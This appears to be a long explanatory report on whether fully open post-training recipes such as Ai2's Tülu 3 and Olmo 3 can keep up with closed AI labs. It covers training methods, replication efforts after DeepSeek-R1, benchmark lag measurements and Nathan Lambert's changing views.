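# Can fully open post-training recipes keep pace with closed AI labs?

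## What a fully open recipe is and what Lambert claims for it

Post-training turns a raw language model into something people can use, such as a chat assistant or an agent that writes and runs code. Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic do this work in private. A few other groups, most notably the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, publish everything another team would need to repeat it. Nathan Lambert, who led post-training at Ai2 until June 2026, now directs the nonprofit Trillium Labs and writes the newsletter Interconnects. He is one of the best-known advocates of open post-training, and in 2026 he also became one of the more pessimistic commentators on it.

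"Can open AI keep up?" can be a question about models that anyone can download or about published instructions for making such models. Lambert thinks the two moved in opposite directions during 2026, so the answer depends on which one is meant.

### From base model to assistant

*An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) describes how a language model takes the text so far, cut into chunks called tokens, and assigns probabilities to the next token. Picking a token and repeating the step produces a passage. A model trained only to do this is called a base model. If asked a question, it may well continue with four more questions, since many web pages look like that.

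Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model, and it relies mainly on three methods. Supervised finetuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. Preference tuning trains it on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model write its own answers and rewards those that an automatic check finds correct, for instance by running the code or comparing a sum with the known result.

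A recipe is the data, code, settings and order of steps that another team would need to repeat a training run. The order matters a great deal. In *Lessons from Nathan Lambert*, Buteau quotes Lambert from an August 2026 podcast, where he compared a recipe to a long sequence of complicated buttons, which also draw on private data and computing power.

In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, the slides for a talk at Cornell, Lambert (2026) describes how the post-training sequence keeps changing. It grew from three stages in 2022 to a longer series in 2024 that included RLVR, and in 2025 it centred on large-scale reinforcement learning. In 2026 leading teams began to train many specialist models and merge them back into one. Lambert thinks recipes changed more in the last year than in the three before it. This pace is a problem for anyone who wants to publish a complete recipe.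 Ai2 meant to release Olmo 3, its most recent major recipe, in June or July 2025 but released it in November.

### Closed, open weights, fully open

A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts. How open a model is depends on whether its developer releases the weights, and on how much the developer releases of what was used to produce them.

Anthropic's Claude is closed because customers can use it but the company keeps the weights and recipe private. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has open weights, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put it 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December. Olmo 3 is fully open, with public weights, training data and code. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves "open source" for fully open models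 and treats openness as a spectrum. His example of an in-between case is Nvidia's Nemotron family, for which Nvidia releases much but not all of the training data. Open weights can also come with licence conditions. Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 require a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the model once they pass a $20 million threshold.

Full openness is rare. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asks that open releases include a data recipe. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that did. Mozilla does point to a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code for a national model.

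A company can give a model away and still keep the recipe secret, because the weights are the product of training and contain no usable record of it. A person with the file can run the model or train it further, but the file doesn't list the example answers the developers used, the tasks on which they rewarded the model, the order of the stages or the attempts that failed. Similarly, a company can hand out a finished conventional program without the source code.

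Companies also have little commercial reason to publish more than the weights. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, from July 2026, Lambert says Chinese companies originally turned to open releases because they needed adoption, attention and feedback, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area. Releasing the weights alone achieves all of that, and publishing the recipe would mostly help competitors.

### Lambert's position from 2025 to 2026

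In *The state of post-training in 2025*, published on Interconnects on 8 January 2025, Lambert said he was far more optimistic about open recipes than he had been a year earlier. Researchers had settled several arguments about which methods work. Costs had also dropped. A human judgement about which of two answers is better cost $5 to $20, while an AI model could supply one for less than a cent. He saw "cause for optimism in open replications of o1", OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Later that month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights.

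Even then, Lambert's optimism had limits. He expected the first copies of o1 to be partial, because he thought OpenAI had also changed the training that comes before post-training. He thought open post-training still fell short of GPT-4, a closed model from 2023. He also estimated that Tülu 3, Ai2's open recipe of November 2024, cost more than $1 million, while Meta's post-training of Llama 3.1 cost more than $50 million.

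A year later he was writing mainly about weights. Lambert (2026) argued in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* on 17 February that each new downloadable model sets off talk of a closing gap, but the gap stays at about six months. He thought a lag of six to nine months was the most likely future. He also expressed some surprise that the big American labs had not pulled further ahead, given their vastly greater resources. He mentioned recipes only in passing, complaining that a general lack of frontier-quality ones makes it hard for businesses to adapt open models to their own tasks.

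In April, in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert asked whether open models can keep up with closed labs. He said the obvious answer was "no, they won't", meaning that they won't keep up in every area. His main technical reason was that reinforcement learning now benefits from feedback on real work, which closed labs could train on directly because people use their coding agents on the job all day. This forecast was again about downloadable models.

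In June, Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that fully open post-training recipes were "about as far behind as they ever have been" and falling further. He had been watching the pace of releases from all labs, "open & closed", and how quickly they were exploiting new methods such as training agents on long workflows. He therefore placed the published recipes behind Moonshot and DeepSeek as well as behind OpenAI and Anthropic. He gave no figure, so this is an expert's impression that can't be checked the way a benchmark lag can. He was well placed to form it, though, since by his own account he never got another big post-training project under way at Ai2 after Olmo 3.

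But one month later, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, he wrote that the gap between open-weight models and the frontier had shrunk from the much-debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. The two judgements are compatible, because a well-funded company can approach the frontier and release its model without explaining how the model was made. Downloadable models then improve while public knowledge of how to make them doesn't.

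At Cornell on 20 November, Lambert described the recipe problem as one of resources. He said complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly moving out of reach for most groups, much as pretraining (making the base model) had by the beginning of 2023. He called this solvable with a lot of funding and commitment. Lambert now runs an organisation that would be a natural recipient of such funding, though that doesn't make his diagnosis wrong. He also said the open literature has for years had large gaps around ideas he expects to matter in five or more years, which gives researchers outside the big labs something worth doing.

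### Near the frontier, or good for science?

Lambert has defended open post-training by arguing that it can stay near the frontier and that it advances the science. The first claim had real support in 2024, when the Tülu 3 team set out to beat Meta's post-training starting from Meta's own base model. He weakened that claim in 2026, specifically for recipes.

Lambert still defends the scientific value of open research. In the same farewell post, he conceded that Ai2's Olmo models were obviously far from the frontier, even compared with others of their size, but argued that their influence didn't come from performance. Open research, he said, sets the language people use to understand AI and trains the next generation of researchers, "even if it's behind what industry has built". He described Ai2's best work as research infrastructure. Once a recipe is public, any graduate student can change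 one step and see what happens.

Less of this work needs a full recipe than one might think. Lambert observed in February that researchers everywhere did their science on Meta's Llama models and then moved to Alibaba's Qwen, and both are open-weight families. His best example of academic work reaching the frontier is also limited as evidence, because it concerns model architecture rather than post-training. The design, called Gated Delta Networks, appeared in late 2024, and by mid-2026 Kimi K3 and other large models used close relatives of it. A full recipe is most needed for questions about training itself, such as whether an ability came from the reinforcement learning or was already present in the earlier data. Researchers can't settle that question without knowing what the earlier data was.

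The two claims also aren't fully independent. If closed labs come to rely on methods that no open recipe includes, findings from open recipes may stop applying to the models most people use. Lambert's answer, in effect, is to work on questions that will stay relevant for a long time. That seems right for basic questions about how training changes a model, but it is less convincing for behaviour that appears only in very large training runs.

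### What the heads of closed labs have said

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both commented repeatedly on their open competitors, mainly about start-ups, downloadable weights and Chinese companies. They have rarely mentioned published recipes.

In June 2023, Rajan Anandan, a former Google vice president, asked Altman whether an Indian start-up could build something substantial in foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products rest. According to Zee News, Altman replied that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", and added that it was their job to try anyway. He was talking about small teams with little money and did not address openness.

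DeepSeek-R1 changed Altman's tone. At the start of February 2025, the programmer Willison (2025) recorded Altman's reply to a Reddit question about releasing weights. Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, though he noted that not all his colleagues agreed and that it wasn't the top priority. He was talking about what OpenAI should release and did not predict whether others would catch up. Storyboard18 reported that in India on 5 February he said people had perhaps taken his 2023 remark out of context, and that he still thought it expensive to stay at the frontier of pretrained models.

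In an interview of 30 July 2025, which The Singju Post (2025) transcribed, Amodei called open source a "red herring" in competition. When a new model such as DeepSeek's comes out, he asks only whether it is better than Anthropic's at the tasks that matter. He pointed out that somebody still has to pay to run the model, and that nobody can read its weights the way one reads source code, so the usual benefit of many people building on each other's work doesn't quite apply. He was explicit that he meant open weights. The argument is much weaker against open recipes, because people can read, alter and build on a recipe. Asked in the same interview why Claude is so good at code, Amodei said that Anthropic doesn't talk about that externally, which illustrates the closed approach.

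By 2026 the discussion was mostly about China. In February Altman told CNBC that Chinese companies were "near the frontier" in some areas, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China's AI Rise 'Remarkable'* (2026). In July, after the release of Kimi K3, he sounded relaxed. Huxiu's *Sam Altman谈Kimi发布、蒸馏与AI安全* (2026), a Chinese account of a podcast interview, reports that he aimed to offer the best model at every price, including open models. He said distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, was not among his ten biggest worries. He expected intelligence to become a commodity and said OpenAI's advantages were computing power, users' habits and brand familiarity, without listing a secret recipe.

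That same month OpenAI joined Nvidia, Microsoft and dozens of other companies in a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called Anthropic the most prominent holdout. Amodei responded on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. He opposed a ban and described open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He argued that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier but can't make them equal or superior, and that they can't build more powerful models without American chips. His "few months" is close to Lambert's three to five, although Lambert thought distillation had contributed little to Kimi K3. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei also said open models only partly address the concentration of power because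 training and running them still takes computing power, which applies to recipes as much as to weights.

In an interview with Politico, Altman said that OpenAI's best unreleased model was far stronger than any Chinese company's best model, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (published 14 October 2026). Outsiders can't test this claim, and he has a strong incentive to make it. If it is true, comparisons between released models understate how far behind the open ones are.

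## How the open recipes work and what they achieved

### Tülu 3, step by step

Tülu 3, which Ai2 released in November 2024, is a recipe for turning Meta's Llama 3.1 base models into assistants. Ai2's later recipes keep its three training stages, and it still provides the cleanest comparison between an open recipe and a company's private one.

For *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) began by collecting prompts, the questions and requests on which the model trains. Their pool held more than 23 million, many from public collections such as WildChat, which contains real conversations with chatbots. To fill gaps, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o write new problems, each from the point of view of a different invented person for variety. They also deleted training prompts that overlapped with the test questions, which removed 11.3% of the data in one popular maths collection.

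The first stage, SFT, used about 940,000 of these prompts. People had written some of the example answers and GPT-4o many of the others, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied Python solutions. For a prompt x and an example answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model assigns to the next token of the example. The team also retrained the model with ingredients left out. Without the maths data, the smallest model, with 8 billion weights, fell from 76.2 to 64.1 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Without the safety data its safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, and most other scores barely moved.

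The second stage was direct preference optimization (DPO). Four models answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated the answers for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. The top-rated answer became the "chosen" one and a lower-rated answer the "rejected" one. DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before this stage. For any answer y, let

g(y) = log[p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)] / (number of tokens in y)

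where p₀ is the frozen copy's probability. A positive g means that training has made the answer more likely. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(β × [g(chosen) − g(rejected)])

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β, here 5, sets how sharply the loss responds to the gap. At the start both values of g are zero and the loss is about 0.69. It falls as the chosen answer gains on the rejected one. Only the gap matters, so the loss can fall even while both answers become less likely. Dividing by length counteracts the tendency of human and AI raters to favour long answers.

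RLVR came last. Its roughly 30,000 prompts were either maths problems or instructions such as "write exactly three paragraphs". The reward v is 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Training raises the average, over the model's own answers, of

v(x, y) − β log[p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)]

where p₀ now comes from the model as it stood after DPO. Averaged over many answers, the logarithm gives the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model has drifted from its starting point. The penalty is there because a model can get better at the checkable tasks while getting worse at everything else. Lambert and colleagues found that more drift usually meant a lower average across all their tests.

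Meta had post-trained the same base models and released the results as Llama 3.1 Instruct, so pretraining can't explain any difference between those models and Tülu 3. With 70 billion weights, Tülu 3 averaged 76.2 over twelve tests and Meta's model averaged 74.1. With 8 billion, the scores were 65.1 and 62.9. A later version of Tülu 3 with 405 billion weights scored 80.7, compared with 79.0 for Meta's model and 81.6 for GPT-4o.

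Tülu 3's lead over Meta's model at 70 billion weights comes entirely from two of the twelve tests: the safety average (88.3 against 76.5) and AlpacaEval, in which an OpenAI model judges chat answers (49.8 against 33.4). On the other ten, Meta's model is slightly ahead, 78.0 to 77.7. An OpenAI model also rated Tülu 3's training pairs, which may have helped its AlpacaEval score, and the Tülu team tuned its recipe on these tests. Tülu 3 therefore seems level with Meta's model rather than ahead of it, but even that was a remarkable result for a public recipe.

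RLVR, the part of Tülu 3 that became famous, contributed little at this size. The model's average score was 72.6 after SFT, 76.2 after DPO and still 76.2 after RLVR. RLVR helped the smallest model more, raising its GSM8K score from 84.3 to 87.6.

### DeepSeek-R1 and two ways to copy it

Two months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) described an experimental model, R1-Zero, trained with reinforcement learning directly from a base model, with no example answers. It earned checkable rewards for correct final answers and for laying out its reasoning in the required format. Its score on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek trained the finished model, R1, by alternating between example answers and reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8%, about the same as OpenAI's o1.

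DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, compares a model's answers to the same problem with one another. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a maths problem and three are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.375. Training raises the probability of each correct answer with a weight of 0.625, its distance above the mean, and lowers the probability of each wrong answer with a weight of 0.375, its distance below. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the problem contributes nothing to training. DeepSeek also divided the differences by their standard deviation, here 0.484, which turns them into 1.29 and −0.77. Tülu 3 had used an older algorithm, PPO, which needs a second network to predict the expected reward.

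DeepSeek released R1's weights, a description of the method, and six smaller models trained on R1's outputs. It did not release the training data or code, so anyone who wanted a working recipe had to reconstruct one.

A team could either collect R1's written reasoning and finetune another model on it, or rerun the reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had compared the two on the same 32-billion-weight Qwen base model. Finetuning on R1's reasoning gave 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% for reinforcement learning alone. For a model of that size, imitation works much better, but it requires a stronger model to imitate.

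Hugging Face, the company that hosts most downloadable models, announced Open-R1 in January 2025 with a plan in three steps: match DeepSeek's small imitation models, reproduce the reinforcement learning, then run the whole sequence from a base model. For the first step, it published R1's solutions to 220,000 maths problems and later a set of 350,000 checked solutions in maths, code and science. Its model with 7 billion weights scored 52.7 on AIME 2024, against 51.3 for DeepSeek's equivalent, but 89.0 against 93.5 on the easier MATH-500. Hugging Face also released code for the reinforcement learning, but the second and third steps did not produce a model comparable to R1.

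Open-Reasoner-Zero, by Hu and colleagues (2025) at StepFun and Tsinghua University, used reinforcement learning. The researchers trained with plain PPO, rewarding the model only for correct answers and not penalizing it for drifting from its starting point, and published their code, data and weights. Starting from a Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters, they reached 48.1% on AIME 2024, just above the 47.0% from DeepSeek's smaller experiment, in a tenth of the training steps. Their model still scored well below R1 itself.

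The OpenThoughts team (Guha and colleagues, 2025) worked on imitation and ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on which questions and answers to include. Surprisingly, Alibaba's QwQ-32B made a better teacher than R1, although R1 scores higher on tests. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues later tested the resulting 7-billion-weight model on their own tests for *Olmo 3* (2025). It beat DeepSeek's small model on AIME 2025, 57.2 to 40.2, but scored much lower on safety, 31.6 to 54.0, so a good recipe for mathematical reasoning evidently doesn't cover everything an assistant needs.

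Hugging Face's leaders expected more than these results show. At the end of 2023, chief executive Clément Delangue predicted that open-source language models would match the best closed ones during 2024. If R1 counts, that happened about three weeks late, but R1 was not fully open. When Open-R1 launched, TechCrunch reported that the project aimed to replicate R1 in a few weeks. That proved far too optimistic for anything beyond the first step. Hugging Face's own full recipe from 2025, SmolLM3, produced a model with 3 billion weights without using reinforcement learning.

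### Olmo 3

Tülu 3 began with Meta's base model, whose training data is secret. For Olmo 3, its fully open release of November 2025, Ai2 trained the base model too. In December it released Olmo 3.1, for which it had simply continued the reinforcement learning for longer. Ettinger and colleagues report these scores for the reasoning model with 32 billion weights:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR (Olmo 3) | After longer RLVR (Olmo 3.1) | Qwen 3 32B |
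|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| IFBench (exact instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 57.5 | 67.3 |

Olmo 3.1 beats Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B at competition maths and at following exact instructions, but loses clearly at programming and science. (A second table in the same paper gives Olmo's GPQA score as 56.7, a difference within the test's noise.) Its biggest lead, on IFBench, is weaker evidence because Ai2 researchers helped create that test and Olmo's reinforcement learning used the companion training set. Alibaba's newer Qwen 3 VL 32B also scores slightly higher than Olmo on AIME 2025, at 78.8. Even so, Ai2 trained on roughly a sixth as many tokens as Alibaba did.

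The main results table compares Olmo 3 with Qwen, Google's Gemma, a small DeepSeek model and other fully open models. It shows that Olmo 3 was competitive among downloadable models of its size. The table includes no closed models, so readers can't tell from it how far Olmo 3 was from the best OpenAI or Anthropic models.

Olmo 3's reinforcement learning subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the weights in the example above stay at 0.625 and −0.375. Dividing would give extra weight to problems the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. Ai2 also dropped the drift penalty after finding that training stayed stable without it.

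Other companies' models generated much of the training material. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 produced the reasoning examples for SFT, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 generated tests used to filter code. For the version that answers without long reasoning, Ai2 also used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, mainly to demonstrate tool use. The preference pairs came largely from a large Qwen model and a very small one.

Finetuning a development model on the large Qwen model's answers lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5. The score rose to 72.9 when the team instead used DPO to make the model prefer those same answers to the tiny model's bad ones. The Olmo model apparently had nothing more to gain from imitating the answers, but could still learn from the contrast between good and bad ones.

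Training the first Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, with 47 days for the base model and nine for post-training. At $2 per chip-hour, that cost $2.75 million. Olmo 3.1 needed another 21 days on 224 chips, or about $226,000 at the same price. Neither figure includes the experiments Ai2 ran to develop the recipe. Most of the computing power for reinforcement learning was used to generate answers. For the 32-billion-weight model, 20 machines generated text for every eight that trained on it.

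### Specialists in 2026, and smaller releases from Ai2

Olmo 3 trained one model on a mixture of maths, code, instructions and chat. In the specialist approach that Lambert described at Cornell, a team instead makes several copies of one model and uses reinforcement learning to train each in a different area, such as maths, programming or web search. The team then trains a single general model to reproduce what the specialists can do.

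DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model describes an early version, in which the company trained specialists in six areas, including mathematics and agentic coding, and used their answers as training data for the final model. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released the same month, used a more direct method in which the general model writes its own answers and the relevant specialist scores them token by token. This differs from averaging the weights of two training runs, as Ai2 did within Olmo 3's SFT stage.

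When Ettinger and colleagues at Ai2 ran reinforcement learning directly on the base model with a mixture of tasks, each skill improved less than in a run devoted to that skill alone. Training specialist models avoids this problem, but an open team would have to build and document separate tasks, graders and training runs for every area. Ai2 has not published a successor to Olmo 3 that uses this approach.

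Ai2's latest releases are much smaller. On 30 November 2026 it began a week of four fully open releases covering small language models, research and web agents, and a multimodal model. The first, according to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, is a family of five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights. The smallest takes about a day to pretrain on a single eight-chip machine. Ai2 also released 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved during training, so that researchers can see when an ability appears.

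The second release, DR Tulu 2, is closer to current post-training. It is an agent with 4 billion weights that searches for documents and writes up what it finds. Ai2 trained it by reinforcement learning on a stored collection of web pages, with no distillation from a stronger model. *Introducing DR Tulu 2* reports that using stored pages cut search fees in Ai2's experiments from $4,548 to $17.52. The agent beat the strongest earlier open research agent by an average of 9.7 points across ten benchmarks. So a small open team can still lead other open systems in a narrow area. A general recipe for a frontier-sized model is a far bigger undertaking, and nothing announced that week attempts one.

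### What full openness lets researchers test

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues ran RLVR on a Qwen maths model with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. Random rewards did little or nothing for Ai2's OLMo models. The researchers attribute the difference to the Qwen model's existing tendency to solve problems by writing Python code, which worked well for it. In their account, the algorithm amplifies existing behaviour even when the reward carries no information. The share of the Qwen model's answers containing code rose from about 65% to over 90% during training.

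Ettinger and colleagues raise another possibility, that Qwen's earlier training data included the test questions. Alibaba hasn't published that data. Much of the open research of 2025, including Open-Reasoner-Zero, started from Qwen models, so some abilities attributed to reinforcement learning may already have been present in those models. In response, Ai2 made a version of Olmo 3 for reinforcement learning experiments and removed any overlap between the reinforcement learning problems and the base model's data.

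Safety research benefits in a similar way. In the Tülu 3 results, the 8-billion-weight model's safety score dropped from 93.1 after SFT to 87.2 after DPO, even as its overall average rose. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, investigates a related failure in OLMo 2 7B, which began during DPO to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and used them to find the preference pairs responsible. Removing those pairs and retraining the model significantly reduced the harmful behaviour. With only the final weights, the researchers could have observed the failure but not traced it to the training examples that caused it or tested the repair.

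Goodfire has since tried to predict such side effects before training starts. Its forecasts of which behaviours DPO would strengthen or weaken explained about 90% of the variation in what the model learned. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels found a similar pattern in Olmo 3 7B Instruct, whose safety-related values strengthened during SFT and weakened during DPO. Ai2's safety score for that model hardly differed between the two stages (89.5 and 89.9), so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed the shift in values.

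When a model picks up a broad behaviour during SFT, filtering out the most suspicious examples often works no better than deleting examples at random, presumably because the model can learn that behaviour from so many examples.

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe models that reject true facts when a question arrives in a particular format, because the training data happened to link that format with a certain kind of answer. They built one tool that finds such failures by querying a model and another that traces them to specific post-training data. Anyone who can query a closed model can use the first tool on it, but only the developer has the data needed for the second.

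## How far behind open models are and how much they copy

### How to calculate a lag

Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for programming and office work, on 1 December 2026. To find its lag, one takes its score on a test and looks up when a closed model first scored as high:

lag = release date of the open model − first date on which a released closed model had the same score or better

Raschka measured the lag with the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Ergo scored 323, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached on 9 June, 175 days before Ergo's release. By the same method, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind.

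The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December.

The length of the lag depends on the definition. Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, measures the time since the release of the closed model that Ergo has now surpassed. Closed models' scores rise in jumps, and an open model usually scores between two closed models. Lambert's rule then gives a longer lag than Raschka's, because it counts from the earlier, weaker closed model rather than the later, better one.

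The gap in ability also grows when progress speeds up, even if the lag in months stays the same. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It calculates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. An open model four months behind is therefore 2 points short at the slower rate and almost 5 at the faster one.

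Hacking is a second example. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research measured the longest hacking tasks the best models can manage, based on how long the tasks take humans. That length has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones. At the newer rate, that lag means closed models can manage tasks about twice as long as open models can, up from about one and a half times as long at the older rate.

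### Three months, four months or seven

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were an average of three months, or about 7 points, behind the best models overall. When it repeated the analysis in May 2026 for the year to date, it found a gap of four months and 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points.

For each day, Epoch took the best open model available and looked for the most recent record-holder that was not significantly better. It recomputed the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. This rule is generous to open models, and the average lag rose to six months when Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright.

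The gap in points also suggests a longer lag, so four months is probably the low end. At 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months of progress. Epoch itself compares the gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

The lag also varies by field. In October 2026, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking skills was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from an earlier estimate of six to ten. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

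A single benchmark can hide how far behind open models are and how much they copy. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of both Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, published in the newsletter SemiAnalysis. They divided recent history into eras and measured how long open models took to match the closed model that began each one. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, which began the reasoning era in 2024, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began the era of agents. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with every era.

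But the closed labs have sped up too. According to the same paper, the leading labs released a model every 120 days on average in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the agent era. Open models took less time to catch up with Opus 4.5 than with o1-preview, but the lag measured in closed-lab releases went from about two to almost three.

### Private tests and unreleased models

A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks separated the eight with private questions from the nine with public questions, which anyone can train for. For each benchmark, it measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing the same. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. Both gaps had been smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and had grown since.

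The larger figure is uncertain. Researchers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty setup can lower the scores. Some of the "private" tests are also only partly private. Still, in a caveat to its own estimate, Epoch AI also says that open models tend to do worse on private tests, probably because their developers tune more aggressively for public ones.

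Amazon (2026) published results for Ergo on both public tests and tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of training:

| Test | Ergo (open) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, public | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1, public | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 | 70.2 |
| Amazon's software tasks, private | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
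| Amazon's very long tasks, private | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 | 72.6 |

The open models match the closed ones on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, but are far behind on Amazon's private tasks. Amazon picked those tasks, which may explain why Ergo beats Kimi there, but it had no reason to choose tasks that favor Anthropic's models. The tasks being private can't fully explain the gap, because the open models also do badly on Terminal-Bench Science, which is public, perhaps because developers have had less time to build practice tasks resembling it.

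Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, presumes that the leading Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmarks than American labs do, but he calls their models genuinely strong. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, he reports that AI researchers he knows were still using the previous version, GLM-5.2, weeks after its release because it was fast and simple.

All of these lags count from the day a closed model went on sale, but labs have their models before then. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They also consider the possibility that Mythos, the Anthropic model they treat as the forerunner of Claude Fable 5, was finished in mid-February, 114 days before Fable 5 came out. Counted from mid-February, Ergo's lag would be 289 days, or about nine and a half months. Amazon presumably didn't release Ergo the day it finished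 training either, so a fair comparison would give a somewhat shorter lag. But closed labs don't always release their best models, so public figures probably understate their lead.

### Open weights from China, and the missing figure for recipes

These lags are for open-weight models, mostly from Chinese companies, not for fully open ones. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai all publish technical reports that outline how they trained their models, but they withhold the training data and most of the tasks and graders they used for reinforcement learning.

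These labs differ in what they release and on what terms. DeepSeek puts few restrictions on its weights and has published some of the software it uses to run large models efficiently. Z.ai has released its reinforcement learning framework, though it first limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners. Moonshot attaches commercial conditions to some of its weights. Alibaba gives away many Qwen models but has offered others, including Qwen3-Max, only as a service.

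GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so the entire improvement came from post-training. noze's *GLM-5.3* quotes Z.ai's announcement: "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3". A team that wanted to repeat the improvement would have only the finished weights and a general description to work from.

There seems to be no published estimate of how far fully open models lag behind closed ones. LLMBase's catalogue *ai2 Models* lists a score of 13.9 for Olmo 3.1 32B Think on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index, but doesn't give the index version. Artificial Analysis changes its tests between versions, so one can't compare this score with the score of about 38 that Lambert cites for Ergo on version 5.

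Scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, give a rough estimate of the lag. LLMBase lists Olmo 3.1 at 59.1%. Anthropic reported 59.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, about 18 months before Olmo 3.1 came out. Ai2 has released no general model of that size since, so by December 2026 the lag on this test was close to two and a half years. This is weak evidence about the quality of Ai2's recipe, because the two scores come from different test setups and Olmo is far smaller than frontier models. Still, it suggests that the three to seven months people quote for "open models" is much too short for fully open ones.

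### Copying in 2023

The idea that open developers could catch up cheaply by copying goes back to the spring of 2023. That May, SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google engineer titled "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI", where a "moat" means a lasting advantage over competitors. The engineer claimed that open developers were doing things with $100 and 13 billion weights that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion.

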